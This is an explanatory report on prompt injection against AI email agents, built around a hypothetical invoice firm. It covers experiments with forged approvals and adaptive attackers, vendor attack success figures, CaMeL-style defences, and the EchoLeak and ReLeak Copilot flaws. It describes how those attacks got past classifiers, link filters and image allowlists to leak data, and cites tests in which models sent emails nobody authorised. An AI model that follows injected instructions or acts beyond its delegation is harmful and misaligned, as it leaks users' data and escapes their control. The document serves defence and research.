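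In the test, two models received each email both with a request for a summary and with a request for replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email. The correct rate is 0% for summary requests and close to 100% for reply requests.

| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, false claim | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
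| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to resist injection | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the user wanted only a summary, the false claim raised the rate by only 3 to 4 points. Without any false claim, Llama already sent an unrequested email about half the time, and the version with security training did so much more often. The figures support the view that an email can't be judged without knowing what the user delegated, but they mostly show models disregarding the delegation even without a false claim. The set-up also encouraged sending, because the models' standing instructions told them to send email directly when appropriate, without asking the user, and a request for a summary doesn't explicitly forbid a reply.

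### Why the paper says "may always"

The title comes from a short proof about claims that an agent can't check. Suppose Harlow emails the invoice agent to say that the firm's purchasing manager has approved a price rise. The claim might be true, or an attacker might have made it up. If the agent has the same information in both cases, it must accept the new price with the same probability, *p*. It will then act on a fake approval with probability *p* and block a real one with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. An agent that accepts only 10% of such emails will block 90% of the real approvals.

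The proof applies only where the agent can't tell a real approval from a fake one, and the paper doesn't claim that such cases exist in every deployment. If the firm's code looks up the approval in its purchasing system, the agent can distinguish the two. An invoice agent with a narrow job and good records can check many of the claims it receives, far more than a general assistant that handles everything in an executive's inbox. The paper also argues that designs such as CaMeL, which stop email text from steering the agent's actions, would reject the real approval along with the fake one.

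The researchers then let an attacker adapt. The original emails had succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only one in 150 scenarios (0.67%). A second copy of the model wrote new emails using feedback from a judge model, with up to 15 tries in each of three parallel runs, and succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, which means much of the improvement came before any revision. The attacker was given the target's standing instructions and advice on which kinds of claim the target tended to accept.

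Sonnet usually failed because it treated quoted text in a thread as the user's own words and had no way to check who wrote it. In the invoice example, the firm or its client's developer could add that check by comparing the quoted message with the mailbox's sent mail. Switching models would be less reliable, because the emails written to fool Sonnet also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

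### What customers can do about the delegation

If the right action depends on the delegation, an agent's resistance depends partly on the customer, who writes the delegation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the effect of its wording in 100 scenarios with no attacker. In each, a colleague's email asked the agent to perform an internal task it was allowed to do and to send an outside contact a message that nobody had approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34, and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the instructions also required the user's sign-off for external communication, the rate fell to zero for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

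Seeing examples of ordinary requests also helped the models stay within what the user had delegated. In another 300 scenarios, the user delegated a type of task without saying what was excluded. Sonnet carried out 29.9% of the requests that went beyond the delegation, but 7.0% after it had handled some ordinary requests. The other two models improved less, from 32.2% to 24.2% and from 36.2% to 24.5%. The researchers point out that an outsider who shapes those early exchanges could teach the agent the wrong limits.

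For the invoice firm, "deal with supplier emails" is a poor instruction because the agent has to guess whether that includes agreeing to a new price. "Confirm or query invoice amounts, and refer everything else to the accounts team" is much better. The model provider can't write this instruction because it doesn't know what the firm allows. It is reasonable to hold the firm accountable for stating the limit clearly, and the model provider for accurately reporting how well its model follows clear limits. GPT-5.2's remaining 12% is a reason to enforce the limit in code as well, especially as nobody was trying to trick the model.

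### The figures developers publish now

Most of the recent figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for Opus 5. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also tested competitors' models with 15 attempts and reported attack success rates of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

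According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, this benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer screen, with 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These outside partners make the test more credible, but Anthropic published the comparison, and its own model won. The stored attacks also can't adapt to the invoice firm's agent.

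Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports, but warns that in some situations the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the July comparison, so the 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol shouldn't be applied to the newer model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, describes two products with the same underlying model but different safeguards, so a customer who knows the model's name may still not know exactly which configuration a developer tested.

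Independent results are scarcer. The technology site VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, raised its success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by using multi-turn conversations. These were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so they provide little evidence of how the model would handle a malicious invoice. The May 2026 paper is closer to the invoice firm's problem and comes from academic researchers, but its highest rates are for models that developers have since replaced.

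Published rates vary widely even for the same model:

| Model | Lower rate | Higher rate | Main difference between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% | 96.7% | Fixed emails, then an adaptive attacker (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 89.3% | New emails with no revision (Abdelnabi and colleagues), then emails refined against another model (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) |
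| GPT-5 | At most 0.2% | 22.8% | Earlier agent benchmarks, then emails written by contest entrants (Abdelnabi and colleagues) |
| SecAlign-70B | 0% | 32% | Contest emails in both, with different selections and instructions (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian; Abdelnabi and colleagues) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.03% | A benchmark collection (Schneier), then an adaptive attacker in a coding client (VentureBeat) |
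| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% | One attempt, then 100 attempts (The Decoder) |

The SecAlign row is the strangest, because the results differ even though the attacks in both tests came from the same contest. In the test with no successes, the agent had instructions to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Those instructions may have made it more careful, or the selected emails may have been easier to resist. Either way, a customer who changes the agent's instructions can't assume that the published rate still applies.

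Results also depend on the client. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the 7.03% rate for Opus 4.8 in a coding client to 2.09%, and that rates were far higher in a web browser. A firm that connects the same model to its inbox through its own client may not get those safeguards. The available tools also determine what can count as a success. An agent that can't send email will score 0% on a test that counts unauthorised emails, even if its model is easily fooled.

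Sample size also matters when no attack succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of similar scenarios, the same kind of attackers might still succeed in up to 2.3% of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also may not apply to the invoice agent, which reads email.

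The firm could get a more useful number by attacking a test copy of its own agent, with the real client, tools and instructions but made-up orders. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) recommend judging the whole sequence of tool actions as well as the final answer. They don't report results for their method, but the advice makes sense for email, because an agent might send Harlow's prices to someone else and then write Harlow a perfectly good reply.

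### How small rates add up

Suppose each attack email has a 0.1% chance of success, and a criminal sends the invoice agent 1,000 of them. If the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of another, the chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds can be lower or higher than it would be if they were. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, 4.7% would grow to 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy scenarios succeed early, and extra attempts on the hard ones add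 few successes.

The same effect would change the invoice example. If half of all agents were impossible to fool and the other half failed 0.2% of the time, the average failure rate would still be 0.1%. But 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen agent would succeed about 43% of the time instead of 63%. In the extreme case, the criminal sends the same email 1,000 times to a model that always responds to it the same way, and the last 999 emails don't raise the chance of success.

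An attacker who learns from each failure, by contrast, raises the chance of success. The firm can lower it by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages, although the attacker may have other addresses. The 63% is best treated as a warning about repeated attempts, since no firm can know in advance how its attackers will behave.

A criminal may also send one email to each of 1,000 firms. At a 0.1% success rate, this produces one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If all the firms use the same model and client, the attempts may well succeed or fail together, so the criminal could get no victims from one round of emails and dozens from the next.

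### "Immune", "2%" and a claim that a customer can check

The Decoder wrote that Anthropic considers Opus 5 "nearly immune" to injection in Anthropic's own software, though this is the outlet's paraphrase. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that layered defences bring the injection success rate down to "~0". The layers he names include the auto mode in Claude Code. A firm that uses Opus 5 through its own email client can't rely on that figure, because its client has different layers.

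A claim of full immunity is the hardest to support, because one successful attack disproves it and, as Nasr and colleagues explain, no number of failed attacks can prove it. A bare "2%" makes clear that attacks can succeed, but readers may assume it means 2% of attackers, or of all malicious emails they will ever receive. "2.0% within 15 attempts, on Opus 5, in 28 scenarios with a collection of 1,130 attacks" is much less catchy, but another tester could check it, and a customer can see that it doesn't cover the invoice agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* takes a similar approach to an earlier 1% rate, saying that it came from an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques and that it represents a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

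In the United States, an overstated security claim can break the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The seller doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone. The seller also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and if the seller says that tests prove something, the tests must actually prove it. A true number can therefore be deceptive if the advertisement leaves out a condition that would change what a reasonable buyer understands.

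In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the underlying model effectively classified only academic writing. Workado settled, and the FTC's order bars it from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

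An earlier case involved a claim closer to one of immunity. In 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, a facial-recognition company, lacked adequate evidence for its claim that a photo or video couldn't trick its system. IntelliVision also settled. Neither case involved prompt injection, and settlements don't bind courts in later disputes. But both cases show what evidence the FTC expects for claims about AI performance.

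Suppose a company builds an invoice agent on Opus 5 and advertises it as "98% secure against prompt injection", based on Anthropic's 2.0% figure. Anthropic didn't test that company's client, tools or instructions, so the company would be making much the same mistake the FTC alleged against Workado. Anthropic is responsible for the accuracy of its figure, but the company needs evidence for claims about its own product. It would also need evidence to tell suppliers that its agent can't leak their prices.

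## Designs that limit an agent whatever a message says

Some researchers assume that a model may follow instructions in any email it reads, so they design the software around it to limit what those instructions can do, rather than trying to lower the model's attack success rate. The best-known result is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which a team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

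### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on a "dual LLM" pattern he proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, sees the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It returns its results under placeholder names, so the planner can have a summary displayed without reading it.

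The CaMeL paper describes a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly asks the quarantined model to find the address. But someone who has tampered with the notes can make that model return a different address, so the assistant sends the document to a stranger even though every step of the plan was right.

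CaMeL deals with this by recording where each value came from. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the values and their tags. This technique is called data-flow tracking or information-flow control. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), such tags most often record integrity (whether the data is trusted) and confidentiality (whether it is secret).

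### An invoice with an unfamiliar reply address

Suppose the invoice firm moves its agent to CaMeL. An email apparently from Harlow bills the firm £6,000 and asks it to reply about payment to pay@harlow-accounts.example. That address is not in the firm's records.

The planner writes a program from the agent instructions and tool descriptions, without access to the email. The program fetches the email, extracts the order number, amount and reply address, looks up the order, compares the two amounts, and sends a confirmation or a query. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which fills in the three fields. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the firm's order history, that instruction may influence the quarantined model, but the model has no tool for sending anything and the program has no step for forwarding the history.

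When the program is ready to send, the tags might look like this:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, billed amount, reply address | The incoming email | The firm and the sender |
| Amount on the order | The firm's order records | The firm and Harlow |
| Northgate's prices | The firm's order records | The firm and Northgate |

If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the reply or asks a clerk, because the address came from the email. If the firm has accepted a policy that allows replies to any address a supplier provides, CaMeL will send the confirmation to a criminal even though it is working as designed.

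The firm could have the program take Harlow's address from the order record instead. But the program finds that record using an order number from the email, so the address still depends on untrusted data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the default as rejecting any call whose arguments depend on untrusted data, even indirectly, so the firm would need an exception for addresses in its own records. An outsider could then redirect the reply to another supplier by quoting that supplier's order number, but couldn't send it to an address outside the firm's records.

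A recipient allowlist would also have caught the unfamiliar address. Tags are more useful when a criminal asks for Harlow's prices from Northgate's hijacked mailbox, because an allowlist would accept Northgate's address. The prices carry a tag that lets only the firm and Harlow read them, so a policy can block any message to Northgate that contains them. This works only if someone has labelled the order records by supplier.

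### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides CaMeL's guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the steps in a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. An email can influence whether the program takes its "confirm" or "query" branch, but it can't add a third branch. The second is that the interpreter applies the policy to every tool call.

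Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the harder attacks in a banking test, and in one configuration it resisted attack in all 141 runs. Those runs covered only 47 distinct combinations of task and attack, so the 95% confidence interval for its resistance extends down to 92.4%. Unlike this measured rate, the design guarantee covers every possible wording of an attack, including untested ones, but it holds only if several assumptions do.

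One assumption is that the request is trustworthy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted in the design. A mail agent could easily break this assumption by accident. If the client pastes the supplier's email into the request, the planner reads the email and is no longer separated from untrusted text.

The interpreter must also track values correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's doesn't. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text makes the result count as trusted. Developers can fix such bugs once they find them, but Garby and colleagues also point out that CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound. CaMeL's creators called such a proof a "crucial direction" for further work. LLMbda, the small programming language that Garby and colleagues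 built, does have a computer-checked proof.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each running CaMeL with no policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction planted in the applicant database caused the agents to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent then included it in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. If the invoice firm adds a second agent to handle its outgoing mail, it should ask whether the connection between the two agents separates instructions from data in this way.

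### What the security costs

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, plus a set of injected attacks. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in the original paper's evaluation. According to Garby and colleagues, that evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, but AgentDojo's scoring software counted this as a successful attack.

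CaMeL reduced task completion more in later tests. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini blocked every attack but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, less than half the rate with no defence. The choice of model may partly explain this result, since GPT-4o-mini is old and small, and CaMeL needs a planner that can write a correct program before it sees any data.

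Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the policies separately from that of the two-model design. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 67% with policies off and 37.5% with them on. Across the two models they tried, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with policies off and none of 588 with them on. So on this test, the policies stopped few attacks and cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. One reason so few attacks succeeded with policies off is that in two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call.

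Stronger models seem to lose less task performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, again with no policies. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. In a separate attack test based on AgentDojo, one of those two, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any defence, so the test showed no security benefit from adding CaMeL to that model. The researchers warn against reading this as general resistance, since the benchmark doesn't include stronger adaptive attacks. The main reason to use CaMeL is to protect against attacks that the test leaves out.

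### What the interpreter can't judge

Tags record where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. Suppose Harlow's email has an invoice for £9,000 attached, but its text gets the quarantined model to report £6,000. That amount matches the order, so the program takes the "confirm" branch. Researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps the plan already contains. The firm could limit the damage by having the program state the order's amount in the reply, so that nobody can read the reply as agreement to £9,000. False text can also reach people. Tallam and Miller give the example of a summary that repeats a document's hidden instruction to a human reader, who might then follow it.

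A policy that is too loose will let harmful actions through. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) describe a system that ties each approval to an exact request, so changing an email's recipient afterwards cancels the approval. They acknowledge that the system can still allow an action involving the wrong person or file if the policy is too coarse. Writing good policies is also a lot of work. In a passage Willison quotes, the CaMeL team says one limitation of its system is that users have to specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says even he has trouble thinking such policies through.

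CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "refer every disputed invoice to the accounts team before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds such rules by checking every path through the program before it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the problem and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

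The hardest cases are tasks whose steps must come from the message itself. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker replaces the file, the agent cannot tell the false payment from the real one, and the CaMeL team excluded this case from the attacks it claims to stop. In another task, the user asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies turned off, its planner wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, which gave the attacker back the control the design was supposed to remove.

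Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, handles some of these tasks through endorsement, where the plan declares in advance that it trusts a specific piece of outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share with policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both through the replaced payment file. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent can't make the legitimate payment either. The invoice firm would face the same choice when a supplier's email specifies where to send the reply.

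### Successors and products in 2026

Most of the successors are still research systems. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. There, the design retained up to 57% of performance with large commercial models but remained open to branch steering.

Microsoft's FIDES is closer to everyday use. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced it and reported a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that developers could use FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, where labels spread automatically through tool calls. In the announcement, Microsoft dismisses defensive prompts and hand-written allowlists as not "deterministic". That criticism is fair for prompts but not for allowlists enforced in code, which give the same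 answer every time. Microsoft has also described prototypes for its GitHub Copilot command-line tool and for MCP.

Google's Chrome browser agent uses a separate Gemini model to review the actions the agent proposes, a design that Google says was partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern. But Chrome's planner reads the web page, and the reviewer is itself a language model that can make mistakes, so the reviewer doesn't provide a guarantee like CaMeL's.

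### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A firm can also limit its agent without any special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three abilities an agent may have: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. Until models can reliably detect injection, Meta advises allowing an agent at most two of these in a session. An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as human approval.

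This rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes any change the agent makes, so it covers harmful actions as well as data theft. The invoice agent has all three properties. Meta's ways of removing one are similar to those the Frontier Model Forum suggests. Accepting mail only from trusted senders doesn't help against Northgate's hijacked mailbox, and the agent can't do its job without the order records.

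The remaining option is to restrict sending, which the firm's allowlist arguably already does. In Meta's example, an email agent satisfies the rule if it can send only to trusted recipients. Such an agent could still send Harlow's prices to Northgate, which CaMeL's reader tags could prevent. The advantage of Meta's rule is that a manager can apply it in an afternoon, using a list of the agent's tools. Meta says that meeting the rule isn't enough, and that a design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

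### Who can vouch for the result

CaMeL lets companies take on some duties they couldn't fulfill before. The company that supplies the interpreter can promise that no tool runs unless the plan calls for it and the policy allows it. The company can test that promise, and perhaps prove it, without knowing anything about the customer's suppliers. It is accountable if a tag disappears or a tool call skips the policy check.

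The supplier can't promise that Harlow's prices will stay private, because that depends on how the firm has labelled its records, which sources it trusts and what exceptions it allows. If the firm accepts the supplier's default policies, the supplier should explain accurately what they permit, and the firm still has to decide whether they suit its work. A default that allows replies to any address in an email might suit a help desk but would be dangerous for the invoice agent.

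The interpreter belongs in the client, because that is where the agent's values are combined. The mailbox provider sees only the finished message, so a firm that brings its own client has to find out whether that client tracks data. The planner's model provider may see even less because, as Willison notes, it never needs to receive the email's contents. It therefore can't watch for malicious messages on the firm's behalf.

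## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security firm, found that a stranger could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the message. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and reported that nobody had exploited it.

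The invoice firm picked its client, inbox and tools separately. Copilot's customers bought a finished product in which Microsoft ran the client, the mailbox and the safeguards, so they had far fewer controls of their own.

### How an email could reach private files

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by Aim's research head, describes the attack in detail. When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context. The search includes email from strangers. Aim's researchers wrote an email that seemed relevant to many common workplace questions, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it eventually. The email's text then got the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address that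 led to the attacker's server.

A "zero-click" attack therefore still requires the employee to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, assumes that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot for something, such as a summary of recent emails. The attacker could get only what was in Copilot's context at that moment, but this included the conversation so far and any files or messages Copilot had just retrieved.

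Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a recipient allowlist would have had no emails to check. The data leaked when the employee's browser tried to display an image in Copilot's answer. A browser loads an image by sending a request to its web address, and the request includes any data hidden in that address. A firm that withholds the "send" tool from its agent may still be exposed to this kind of leak.

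### The controls that failed, in order

The first control was a classifier that screened messages for injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim's email got past the classifier because it read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult but not impossible to detect, which fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's later results with other classifiers.

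Once the email got through, nothing separated it from the private data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, because an outsider used an email to exploit the employee's access through Copilot. CaMeL's reader tags are meant to prevent this kind of leak.

Copilot's filter removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. It also missed some of the ways to write an image. The images mattered more because a browser loads them automatically, while a user has to click a link.

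The last control was a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The attacker's site wasn't on it, but many of Microsoft's own sites were, and some of those ran services that would fetch another web address on request. The researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation. They then found one in Teams that required nothing from the employee. The browser sent the data to an approved Microsoft site, which passed it on to the attacker. The invoice firm's entry for postbox.example had a similar problem, since both lists approved a domain without limiting what outsiders could do there.

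| Control | Owner | What a customer could change in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening messages for injected instructions | Microsoft | Ordinary spam settings, which were unlikely to catch a plain business email |
| Separating outside content from private data | Microsoft | What each employee, and therefore Copilot, could open |
| Removing outside links and images from answers | Microsoft | Nothing known |
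| Limiting where the browser could send data | Microsoft | Nothing known |

The employee probably wouldn't have noticed the leak. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the researchers got it to leave out their email. Reddy and Gujral say that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

### Four months from report to fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began fixing it in April and deployed the full fix in May. On 11 June, Microsoft published its advisory and Aim released its research. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Aim had withheld the details until the flaw was fixed.

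In its advisory, which the vulnerability database exploitDog reproduces in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and tells users they don't need to do anything. The flaw's entry in another database, GCVE, is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning the flawed software ran only on the provider's side. With ordinary software, customers are responsible for installing the maker's patches, but here they could not speed up the fix or neglect to apply it.

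Microsoft assigned the 9.3 score. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 7.5, which is "high" rather than "critical", according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both entries describe a network attack that needs no special access or user action. The scores measure severity and don't indicate whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is credible, because Microsoft ran the services the data would have passed through, and Aim didn't know of any victims either. But customers would have had trouble checking the statement, since the theft would have looked in their own network records like a browser loading an image from a Microsoft site. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, could have been even harder to spot. OpenAI's servers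 made the outgoing request, so the customer's monitoring might have recorded nothing.

### What a careful customer could have done

Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation". Aim sold protection for AI systems, so it had a reason to stress how helpless customers were, but Microsoft's own announcements mostly support the claim.

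Microsoft's data loss prevention policies let administrators restrict which material Copilot can process. In April 2025, Microsoft added to its public roadmap a plan to extend these policies to emails with sensitivity labels, such as "confidential". On 5 June, it announced a preview for that month and general release in August, by which time it had already fixed EchoLeak. The control covered only emails sent since the start of 2025. It could have kept Copilot from leaking a labelled email, but it wouldn't have stopped Copilot from reading the attacker's unlabelled one.

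Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches "reportedly" gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. If so, the options were hard to find. In August 2025, a customer on Microsoft's forum couldn't work out how to keep Copilot away from external email. Kidd_Ip (2025) suggested automatically labeling every outside message and denying Copilot access to anything with that label. If this workaround already worked in January, it may be an exception to Ravia's claim, but an administrator would have had to think of it without knowing that the flaw existed.

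On 5 May 2026, almost a year after it disclosed EchoLeak, Microsoft announced a dedicated setting for blocking external email. The preview began in June 2026. According to itelio's *Microsoft Purview*, Microsoft originally planned to finish the rollout by August but has since postponed general release to June 2027. The setting is off by default.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test of the preview in which Copilot, with the block on, could no longer find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The block also applies to messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so employees may suddenly get different answers to the same questions. It also hides email sent by trusted partners from Copilot, as well as email from sister companies with separate Microsoft 365 accounts. The article suggests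 limiting the block to likely targets, such as executives. That seems sensible for an assistant that mostly answers questions about internal work, but a similar block would leave the invoice agent with nothing to read.

In early 2025, a cautious customer's main options were cruder. It could withhold Copilot from employees who handled secrets, or reduce what those employees could open. Either step would have limited the damage without fixing the flaw.

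Customers had some reason to take these steps. On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". A well-informed security team could have known that an assistant with access to both private files and strangers' emails was risky. It couldn't have known about the gap in the link filter or the Teams service, because Microsoft and Aim kept those secret until June, so customers can't fairly be blamed for failing to react before then. The secrecy was reasonable, since publishing the details in January would have helped attackers while leaving customers with little to do except switch Copilot off.

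### Microsoft's failure or the customers' choice

Microsoft owned all the controls that failed, and only Microsoft could repair them. It knew about the flaw for roughly four months while customers kept using the product. Porter and colleagues propose that a party can have a duty only if it is able to fulfill it. By that standard, the duty to fix EchoLeak could only have been Microsoft's.

Customers chose to connect their private data to an inbox open to strangers, and that choice was one of the causes. They would bear more responsibility if they had assembled the combination themselves, as the invoice firm did. But Microsoft sold Copilot with email, files and chats already connected, and searching across them was much of the product's appeal. Customers had good reason to rely on Microsoft to make that combination safe, because no other company could see how it worked.

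Customers decided which employees got Copilot and what those employees could open. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* notes that outdated sharing settings, public links and overly broad group permissions often give employees access to more than their employer intended. If a firm had let every clerk open its payroll files, an attack on any clerk could have exposed those files. So it seems fair to hold Microsoft accountable for the flaw, and each customer for how much private data its permissions exposed to the flaw. Whether an injured outsider could claim compensation, for instance by arguing that Copilot was a defective product, is a separate legal question.

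### What the fix left open

Microsoft closed the routes that Aim had reported. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot also began to strip certain links and embedded images from outside content. They expect that strict limits on where the browser can send data would stop this kind of theft, but that labels around outside text would fail if used alone. They base this judgement on the public record and did not reproduce the attack or run experiments. Their view is plausible because only the limits are enforced outside the model.

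Copilot still had to read strangers' emails alongside private files, and researchers kept finding new ways to exploit this. In December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click flaws. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, which had bought Aim and its research team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, each attack began with an email that got past Microsoft's screening, and each used a different exit:

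- Copilot put private data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched it. This closely resembles the Teams route in EchoLeak.
- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background systems opened the address while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the chat had ended.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, from an environment that Microsoft's documentation described as cut off from the network.

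The second and third routes used Copilot's abilities to create files and run code, so each new feature needs its own check on where data can go. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. The researchers knew of no affected customers. They concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their company sells AI security products, but Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the flaws were real.

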